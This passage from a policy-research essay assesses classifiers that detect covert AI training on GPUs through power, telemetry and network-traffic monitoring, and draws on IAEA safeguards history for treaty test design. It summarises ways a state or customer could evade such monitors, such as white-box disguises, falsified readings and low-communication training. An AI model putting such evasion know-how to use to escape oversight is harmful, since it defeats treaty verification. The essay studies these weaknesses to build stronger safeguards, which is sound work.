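Rahman and Tajdari also report how well the classifier detected each round's new disguises before the defenders retrained it. The previous section proposed this kind of test, a new attack on a frozen classifier, for certification. The classifier scores lower on it.

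| Round | New disguises | Detection before retraining | Held-out detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulated utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Less memory, or imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training passed off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | White-box | 6–100% | 43–87% |

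The rates in the last column are higher because the classifier could train on other disguises from the same round, which often used a related idea. For example, once the classifier had trained on some multi-GPU disguises, it caught almost all of the others, but when the whole approach was new, the lowest detection rate for any of them was only 71%. A state that invents a new approach would face a classifier that hasn't trained on that approach.

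The result also depends on the route. LoRA adapts an existing model, so the 43% applies mainly to further training of a model obtained abroad. Training a large model from scratch requires many GPUs, and the held-out results are much better for multi-GPU workloads. But none of the four multi-GPU families involved white-box access, so the test omits the strongest attacker on the most important route.

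### Run counts and false alarms

The 421 disguised runs average about 21 per family, fewer than the 29 needed to show a 90% detection rate. With no misses, 21 runs would support a claim of a detection rate of about 87%.

Even that is too favorable, because repeated runs of one program are not independent. The 20 families contain 51 variants, and ten families have only one variant each. If each separately written disguise counts as one trial, those ten families have one trial each, which is almost no evidence about other disguises of the same type.

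The percentages also score individual windows rather than whole runs, so the weakest results could look worse than they are. A day has 2,880 separate 30-second windows. If the classifier flagged 43% of them on every chip that used the hardest disguise, each chip would collect about 1,230 flags a day. A compliant chip would collect about 88, because the classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of non-training windows. A daily count would easily separate the two. But a daily count would not help if the classifier always flagged some versions of the disguise and never flagged others.

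If every flagged window counted as an alarm, 88 false alarms a day from one GPU would mean about 880,000 a day at a site with 10,000 GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari start a new window every 15 seconds, so the windows overlap and the number of flags would double. Assuming independent errors and no further processing, the classifier would need a false-alarm probability of about four in ten million per window to keep the chance of falsely accusing a single chip at 3% over a 29-day run. The measured rate is more than 80,000 times higher.

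Combining windows solves this only if the errors are scattered. If they all came from the same 3% of permitted workloads, about 300 of the 10,000 GPUs would be flagged continuously. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average, so they cannot show what pattern of flags an honest customer would produce over a month.

Their collection also contains far more training than most inspected sites would, with about 62% of the runs training a model. At a site where hidden training takes up 1% of the windows, the same error rates would make three-quarters of all flags false. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides should test a monitoring system to find its typical false positives and agree on how an investigation escalates. The investigation must end by attributing the alarm to technical error or malice.

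### Routes and methods that the test did not cover

The table compares the study with the graph of routes to covert training.

| Route or method of concealment | What Rahman and Tajdari tested | Weakest held-out result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised training on one monitored GPU | 16 families | 43% |
| Disguised training on up to eight monitored GPUs in one machine | Four families, none white-box | 99.6% |
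| Training on a cluster of many machines | Not tested | None |
| Disguises written in custom low-level code | Not tested | None |
| False or replayed readings | Assumed to be impossible | None |
| A run split among foreign cloud providers | The disguises a customer might use, but no combining of evidence between providers | None |
| Training on unmonitored chips | Outside the method's reach | None |

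Finishing a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month takes about 10,000 H100 chips, 1,250 times as many as the largest machine in the study has. Rahman and Tajdari expect large clusters to be easier to monitor, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and a cheater has to disguise that traffic too. Their multi-GPU results support this, but only within a single machine.

All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard programming framework. An attacker who writes code directly for the chip has finer control over how it works. The tests also covered only NVIDIA chips, and the permitted work did not include serving many users at once, which is what most of an inference company's chips do.

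New NVIDIA GPU models seem to be a smaller problem. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on ordinary workloads on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate each time. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU model often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so inspectors need recordings from a range of hardware.

The assumption that the readings have not been falsified matters most when the operator is a state that owns the chips. To protect the readings, Rahman and Tajdari specify a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a cryptographic signature on the data, and a secure start-up process for the monitoring software. Until engineers have built and attacked these protections, detection of false readings has no score, rather than a low one, and the misuse route stays open.

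### Does the energy cost of training favour the defender?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favors the defender. Training, including the backward pass, uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. A cheater can spread that energy use over time or do less training, but cannot train without using the energy.

The comparison holds for a fixed number of tokens, but a monitor does not observe how many tokens a chip processes. A server that answers three times as many requests may use as much energy as a training run. Inspectors can use total energy to detect hidden training only if they know how much declared work a chip did and how much energy that work should have needed.

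In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. It still varied twofold when they allowed only one 16-bit format. They then compared pairs of runs that did the same declared work and used the same total energy. One run in each pair also did hidden work, equal to between 19% and 41% of what the chip could have computed in that time at its peak rate for the declared format.

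In the worst-case calculation, inspectors know the declared number format but cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, the amount they cannot rule out falls to about 34%. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power reduce it to 5.9%.

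If the 5.9% figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, it would amount to nearly 2×10²⁶ operations over a year, or about twenty runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and do not claim that the figure extends to a whole facility, but it would have to be much smaller before anyone could enforce a 10²⁵ FLOP limit with energy measurements alone.

The other half of the argument is that evasion is too expensive. Rahman and Tajdari consider it uneconomic for the largest models but did not measure the cost. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on a single GPU and found that each reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. A run that normally takes 29 days would then take between 40 and 94 days on the same chips. That might deter a company racing its competitors, but as *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* points out, an actor with other motives can pay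 and wait. The delay would still give inspectors more time to notice the run.

Energy is more useful as a cross-check on other readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts. With four types of disguise it drew 180–230 watts, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. Only the wall meter's readings included this extra power.

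### Later tests with external sensors

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used a current probe, which does not rely on the operator's own readings. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on AI models not in its training data. They then left each of their four disguises out of the training data in turn. The classifier detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for LoRA mixed with inference, the kind of disguise that was also hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

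Gargiulo and Kulp then added a check for the brief drop in current when training updates the weights, and detection of the fourth disguise rose to 98–100%. They chose the check after seeing which disguise the classifier missed, so this is no longer a held-out result. The check also added false alarms when they set its threshold on some recordings and tested it on others. The test has 170 recordings of each disguise, many more than the 29-run rule requires, but each lasts only five seconds and all come from one GPU.

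Kimpson tried two of their published classifiers on his own recordings, made with the same models of GPU and probe. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with declared inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt processing, a normal part of inference, as training. The version without that training wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing but completely missed the hardest of the three runs. These results show that a score from one laboratory may not carry over to another, even on the same type of chip. They don't fairly rank the classifiers, because his set-up differed in sampling rate and workload design.

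With complete and honest recordings of the declared work, Kimpson's own monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five groups of disguises. Even the lowest rate is excellent, but some groups contain very few runs. One disguise had only one run, as did each way of dividing the chip between training and inference. The run closest to declared work only just crossed the alarm threshold. Kimpson did not test LoRA mixed with inference, or any disguise that adapted to the monitor.

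His false-alarm test avoids the problem of isolated windows, because an alarm starts only when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong. The monitor raised no alarm during declared inference, but the test included only 28 minutes of it, so the result is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day.

Kimpson and colleagues' test of a simulated power meter comes closest to the scoring that the previous section recommends. They judged whole runs, tried eight strategies for hiding training and reported the most successful one. That strategy hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. But evidence accumulated across windows, so over a day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per run.

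The strategy made training less efficient, although it did not reduce operations per second. In small-scale experiments, a model needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same loss. The detector's worst-case result, 87%, passes the 67% target and narrowly misses 90%. However, the electricity traces were synthetic, and the method looks for training in which many chips work in step. Until someone repeats the test at a real facility, the 87% supports the method but doesn't show how well it would work at any particular installation.

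### Monitoring chips that the inspector does not trust

An inspector can also test how busy a chip is by sending it puzzles and timing the answers. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assuming that the operator may have altered both the GPU and the computer that controls it. Three of their four probes use calculations that compete with other work for the processor, so an answer takes longer if the chip is busy.

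The fourth tests the chip's memory. The inspector fills a large part of it with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a calculation that requires all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 GB of test data, this delayed the answers by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to recognise. When a 72-billion-parameter language model ran on the same chip, some of the test data no longer fitted and the delay appeared.

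Rahman and Tajdari describe the work of Monfared and colleagues as a way to detect training, but the experiments measure how much of a chip is in use. Monfared and colleagues ran the probes alongside inference, not training, and did not calculate false-alarm or miss rates. The test also identifies only the model of GPU that responded, so an operator with a spare, undeclared chip of the same model might be able to run the test on that one instead. The test could still help check chips that are supposed to be idle. On working chips, the memory test takes up memory that permitted models need, and the other three probes slow inference.

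A third approach limits what the chips can do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype that caps traffic between machines. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, supervised the project. The cap should block large training runs, in which machines that hold copies of a model must regularly exchange their calculated changes to the weights. It should still allow inference, because copies that only answer users don't need to communicate with each other.

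They illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes takes up about 1.3 terabytes. A machine that sends and receives one set every ten seconds needs roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. A token takes about two bytes, so a group of 72 GPUs that each produce 10,000 tokens a second needs only about 1.4 million bytes per second.

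The prototype had two machines with two A100s each. Traffic between them averaged 2–3 GB per second during training and about 10 kB per second during text inference. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, peaking at about 700 kB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which machines exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150–200 MB per second, which set off their alarm.

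A hard cap slows a cheater much less if the training method needs little communication. Transferring 10 terabytes takes under an hour and a half at 2 GB per second, but would take 116 days at a cap of 1 MB per second. The 100 gigabytes of the DiLoCo run would take only 28 hours at the same cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, which would catch that transfer because a link running constantly at the cap carries 3.6 GB an hour. Further progress in low-communication training would weaken both the cap and the alarm.

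The paper lists other weaknesses. Loading a permitted model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so the rules need an exception for it. The monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its reports. The cap also does not stop training that fits inside one group of connected chips. The test used a single low-communication method at one setting, which is one trial under the run-count rule, so the result shows that detection is possible but not how reliable it would be.

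If inspectors combine a traffic cap with a power or telemetry classifier, multiplying the two safeguards' chances of a miss would be unsafe for LoRA. LoRA involves less traffic between machines, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, and its small updates also make it the hardest disguise to detect for both Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's. On the route that starts from a foreign model, the two safeguards could therefore miss the same runs.

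### Is training versus inference too coarse for a treaty?

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of workload a chip is running. Treaty monitors may also need to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, or inference on one model from inference on another. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), an agreement would probably allow some training, such as small runs or runs in narrow and safe fields, so monitors would have to verify that only approved work is done. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a traffic cap cannot distinguish between inference on two different models.

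Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. Suppose nine-tenths of the computing in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP goes into generating attempts at a task, which the chips run as inference. A perfect classifier would label only 10²⁴ FLOP as training, so the run would appear to be a tenth of its real size. If separate chips generated the attempts, those chips might run no training.

Finer distinctions require more intrusive evidence. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite work by Baker and colleagues, Cankaya, and others on network taps, which record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors can then rerun some of the recorded work on their own computers and compare the results. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that checks random samples of records the operator has committed to in advance. It is meant to separate training from inference,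 verify that only approved models are in use, and link each forward pass to the hardware it ran on and the time it ran. A company would have to let the system handle its users' requests and its models' answers, which power metering does not require.

The objection is decisive against a treaty that defines compliance by a classifier's label. It is weaker if inspectors only use the label to choose where to look next. In the reinforcement-learning example, a chip that both generates attempts and trains would still show training about a tenth of the time, well above the 3% of windows that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags by mistake. That would justify a closer look, if the agreement gives inspectors the right to one.

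Kimpson's monitor partly avoids the problem because it does not need to decide whether a chip is training. In principle, it could support a rule that allows only listed workloads. But all the AI work in his test came from one small design with 168 million parameters, so it is still unknown whether approved and unapproved models draw different enough current to be told apart. If the parties trust none of these methods, *The Closing Window* suggests they may have to open all their workloads to inspection or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would also end the permitted inference.

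## Who draws up the list of routes, and who may see it

Whoever writes the test cases decides which kinds of cheating a classifier has to catch. If one party to an agreement suspects that the test cases favour another, it may reject an alarm even when the classifier is right. The IAEA faced this problem when it moved from one standard for all states to a separate plan for each, and its members argued about the change for years.

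### From a common checklist to a plan for each state

The Safeguards Criteria were a common checklist. They covered inspectors' field checks, evaluations at headquarters, the type of measurement for each category of material, and principles for using seals and cameras, according to Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*.

The Criteria assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into weapon components, so a reactor got the same inspections whether the state had a reprocessing plant or no other nuclear facility. This made equal treatment easy to check, but the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) acknowledges a drawback. Staff had worked out the checks in the 1980s by analysing how a state could divert material from each type of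 facility, but the Criteria listed the checks without the objectives behind them. Inspectors came to concentrate on completing the list. A developer whose classifier only has to pass a fixed set of tests has a similar incentive to concentrate on those tests.

A State-level approach starts with the objectives and gives inspectors some choice in how to meet them. The IAEA considers six "State-specific factors" when it sets priorities and chooses measures. The possible AI counterparts in the last column of the table are new.

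| State-specific factor | Nuclear example | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement, and the IAEA's latest conclusion | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | The agreement covers all training, or only listed chips |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | The state could build an enrichment plant | Number of chips, their type and how they are connected |
| Capabilities of the national or regional accounting authority | The authority carries out its own inspections | The regulator audits a register of chips |
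| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures | The state can accommodate remote monitoring | The site accepts inspectors' power sensors |
| Cooperation | Reports arrive on time and inspectors get visas | The operator answers questions about alarms promptly |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Power cuts interrupt electronic equipment | Sensors often lose data |

Cooley and Moran stress that the factors are not grades for good behaviour. They also limit how far inspectors can rely on a national authority. The authority is usually part of the government, so inspectors must assume it would be complicit in any diversion by the state. By the same reasoning, a national AI institute's tests of its own country's classifier could save inspectors some work but could not replace the inspectors' own tests.

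Tailored approaches can save money. In 2014, the 53 states with tailored approaches held 75% of all safeguarded nuclear material and took up about half of the safeguards budget, according to the IAEA. Another 55 states, which had comprehensive agreements but no additional protocol, held 2% of the material and took up more than 20% of the budget. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in other ways. The 55 included Iran, where inspections were unusually intensive.

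The drawback is a greater dependence on judgement. Bytchkov and Cooley point out in *IAEA Safeguards System* that the results depend on what each state evaluation group believes about a state's technical capabilities and how long the state would need to develop a missing one. Two groups could therefore set different objectives for similar states. The IAEA tries to prevent this with common guidance, a committee that reviews every new approach and, more recently, the Pathfinder software.

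### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The IAEA had used the term "State-level concept" since 2004, but serious objections began only at the June 2012 meeting of its Board of Governors. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* reconstructs the dispute from documents and interviews with people involved. Some states could not tell how the concept differed from "integrated safeguards", the IAEA's existing programme of tailored approaches, or which states it already applied to. Russia accused the IAEA's staff of making decisions "behind closed doors".

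The critics' main fear was that politics would influence inspections. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations, based largely on American intelligence. The IAEA had also called its methods "information-driven", which some members took to mean that intelligence agencies would direct the inspectors. It dropped the phrase after 2011. Other members suspected the IAEA of seeking an indirect way to use the powers of the additional protocol in states that had never accepted one.

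States objected most to three of the six factors. Some thought that judging national accounting authorities would disadvantage developing countries. Several objected that cooperation was hard to quantify and could be used to disguise guesses about a state's intentions, and they had similar doubts about the IAEA's "experience" in a state.

IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano presented a report on the State-level concept in August 2013. Mayhew calls the reaction "vitriolic". At the Board meeting, one senior official said that integrated safeguards and the State-level concept were different, while another said they were the same. The IAEA then promised a second report and spent a year consulting its members. It received 18 written responses and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014.

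In the resulting report, published that August, the IAEA stated that the list of six factors was exhaustive and excluded political considerations. It promised that the concept would give neither states nor inspectors new rights or obligations, and would not substitute for an additional protocol. It also said that most of its information came from the states themselves and from its own inspections. Information that one state provided about another made up a very small part, and the IAEA had found some of it not credible.

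For the disputed factors, the IAEA named facts it could record, such as when reports arrived and whether inspectors received visas. Mayhew considers this a sufficient answer on cooperation. Naming these facts settles what inspectors should record, but someone must still judge how many late reports justify an extra inspection.

The IAEA conceded little about the method, keeping the tailored approaches, all six factors and the use of intelligence from member states. The main changes were clearer definitions and a commitment to consult. According to Mayhew, even some of the more vocal critics received the second report well. But in October 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative on the Board, still complained that members had to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information".

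The work continued despite the remaining objections. Bytchkov and Cooley report that by 31 December 2019 the IAEA had developed State-level approaches for 132 of the 183 states with safeguards agreements in force. For 67 of these, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Another 37 had an additional protocol but not yet that conclusion, 27 had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and one was a nuclear-weapon state. The other 131 held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with comprehensive agreements, measured in significant quantities.

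Berdennikov helped write joint principles with Russian, American and Australian colleagues, which appeared in NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020). The group accepted different inspections for different states, on several conditions. States with the same type of agreement should have the same general objectives, only objective factors should count, and inspectors should address every technically feasible route. The group also asked for procedures that states could see and understand, which states would need to judge whether the IAEA was meeting the other conditions. The group spoke for no government, but its agreement suggests that secrecy and poor explanation caused more of the dispute than the idea of tailored inspections did.

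### What secrecy protects and what it costs

While developing an approach, the IAEA consults the state about measures in the field, such as unannounced inspections or remote cameras, and discusses the relevant parts of the approach document. It does not give out the document itself, even to that state.

A state that knew its inspectors' priorities could choose the route they watched least, so the random choice in the earlier two-route example had to stay secret. A safeguards approach may also need protection because it draws on commercial secrets or information another government supplied in confidence.

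The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the work. Bytchkov and Cooley note that nobody had independently assessed how effective or efficient the approaches were. A state cannot confirm that the IAEA treats it the same as its neighbours, who in turn cannot tell whether inspectors did enough to justify a favourable conclusion about it.

Bytchkov and Cooley recommended standard methods for assessing a state's capabilities and how long each route would take, and a technical procedure for setting performance targets. They also wanted the IAEA to explain how it evaluates states and to report results state by state. Other participants in the NTI project suggested reviving a classified technical report for member governments, or appointing a "safeguards auditor" who could compare the approaches without publishing them, though states would have to trust the auditor instead.

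### Should every state face the same tests?

An AI inspectorate could give every state's classifier the same tests, as under the Safeguards Criteria, or fit the tests to each state. The proposal here, which is not IAEA practice, is to fit the tests to each state's hardware but assume that all states are equally skilled at evasion.

The tests a state needs depend partly on how many chips it has, which inspectors can count. A state with 80,000 monitored chips needs the burst test described earlier, with its one-day deadline. A state with 2,000 chips would need 145 days for the same run of 10²⁵ FLOP even if it used them all, so the burst test is irrelevant there. A test in which training takes up 1% of the site's work is also irrelevant, because the state would have to devote about 40% of its capacity to the run to finish within a year.

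Skill at disguising AI workloads is harder to measure than the ability to reprocess spent fuel, and it spreads faster. A state may need years to build a reprocessing plant, but it could copy or buy a good disguise within days. The old assumption behind the Criteria therefore suits this case, and testers should assume that every state has the best disguise the testers know of.

Detection targets should also start at the same level for every state. The IAEA may accept a lower detection probability for some steps in a state with the favourable conclusion, which it reviews every year. It could not renew Libya's conclusion for 2019 because inspectors could not reach all the relevant sites. In the AI case, a state that began cheating just after its annual review could complete twelve 29-day runs before the next one. A good record might therefore justify fewer visits, but not a lower target for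 a classifier that is the main safeguard on its route.

Rival states would probably insist that the other side's tests be no easier than their own. They could publish a rule that converts the number of chips, the hardware and the permitted work into a list of test cases. Two teams applying the rule separately should produce the same list, and any differences would show where the rule still depends on judgement.

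### Which cases to publish

The parties can safely publish the reference violation, the deadlines, the targets, the general classes of disguise and the scoring rule. They should also publish the permitted workloads in the false-alarm test, so operators can point out lawful work that is missing. The inspectorate should hold back the specific disguised workloads it will use for certification, so developers cannot train on them.

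Rahman and Tajdari published the code for their disguises and invited other researchers to defeat the classifier. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes their 20 families unsuitable as hidden tests for any later classifier.

Leaks can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose it catches half of all unfamiliar disguises and every disguise it has trained on. If 35% of the hidden cases leak to the developer and the classifier trains on them, its average score rises from 50% to 67.5%, just enough to meet a 67% target. Worst-case scoring reduces this risk because the classifier can still fail the test by missing a single hard case that has not leaked.

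Like held-out families, hidden cases lose their value once developers have seen the results, so testers should then retire and publish them. If each certification used eight cases, a stock of 60 would last for seven certifications. The inspectorate therefore needs a permanent team to write new cases, and it would do better to spend most of its secrecy budget on that team than on protecting old ones.

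Hidden cases could also revive the suspicions of 2012, because a tester could secretly give one state harder cases than another. To rule out later substitutions, the inspectorate could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each case before the test. This short code is calculated from the file and does not reveal its contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. After the case is retired, all parties can check the fingerprint and rerun the test. The fingerprint does not prove that the cases were chosen fairly, so an auditor acceptable to both sides should review them beforehand.

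### When the cheater has a copy of the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari call white-box evasion "a disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier. The description fits one of the two kinds of cheater they consider, a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, because the company has no reason to give its customers the detection software.

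A government is unlikely to accept accusations based on a classifier it cannot examine, so states that distrust each other would not need to steal a copy. Each would want to confirm that the classifier treats both sides' chips alike, that nobody has built in a secret way to suppress alarms, and that the software collects only what the agreement allows. But a state with a copy for these checks can also use it to test ways of disguising its workloads, in private and as often as it likes.

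The normal opponent is then an evader with white-box access to the classifier, so certification for a treaty should rest on the white-box result, which was as low as 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

One objection is that experts from both sides could examine the classifier in a secure room without taking a copy away, which would limit the number of disguises a state could try. But the experts would still report to their governments, which could use what they had learned to build an imitation and practise on it. This secrecy may slow a cheater down, and the delay may be worth having for a domestic regulator, but a treaty should not depend on it.

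The parties can make the method public and still keep the sampling schedule secret. Nuclear inspectors already do this. Their sampling formula is public, but a state does not know which containers they will select. In 2014, the IAEA was using short-notice inspections at 46 facilities and had arrangements for unannounced ones at 50.

Suppose inspectors examine ten five-minute recordings from each chip every day. If the operator knows the times, it can stop training for those 50 minutes and train openly for the other 96.5% of the day. If the times are random and secret, an operator that trains openly for half the day has only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding all ten. To escape detection, it would have to disguise the training all the time and accept the loss of speed.

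To keep either side from rigging the schedule, each side could commit to a secret random number in advance. They would reveal and combine the numbers only after the sensors had locked the recordings. The combined number is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly.

A disguise that always works will also work at the sampled times, so the secret schedule is most useful for choosing which work inspectors will rerun.

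### When to repeat the tests

The IAEA authorises equipment before inspectors use it routinely. It tests whether a camera or seal is reliable in the field and has specialists look for ways to defeat it, which is called vulnerability assessment. Inspectors may also share equipment that belongs to the state or the operator, but, as Cooley and Moran explain, only if the IAEA can authenticate and independently calibrate it.

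A classifier needs the same two kinds of examination, one of its performance and one of its resistance to attack. The approval should name the software version, the alarm threshold, the sensor and the chip models. The table lists proposed responses to changes.

| Change | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier or new threshold | Everything, including the adaptive attack |
| New chip model | Disguised and permitted workloads on that chip |
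| New sensor or sensor software | Everything, plus an attempt to falsify the readings |
| Large increase in a site's chips | Bursts, and runs hidden in a small share of the work |
| New type of permitted work | False-alarm tests, and disguises that imitate the new work |
| New reference violation | Every case whose size or deadline changes |
| Discovery of a practical new disguise | That disguise, on every approved classifier |
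| No known change for a year | A new adaptive attack |

A new chip model should trigger a retest even if earlier results transferred well. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on one data-centre GPU model and tested it on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. That may be good enough to continue monitoring while testers examine the new chip, but an error rate of several per cent is too high to extend the old approval without a test.

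Inspectors also need a fallback for the weeks between the discovery of a new disguise and the approval of a repaired classifier. Just as the IAEA remeasures material after a seal breaks, an AI inspectorate could rerun a larger share of the declared work at the affected sites. This would cost more but would not force an honest operator to switch off its chips.
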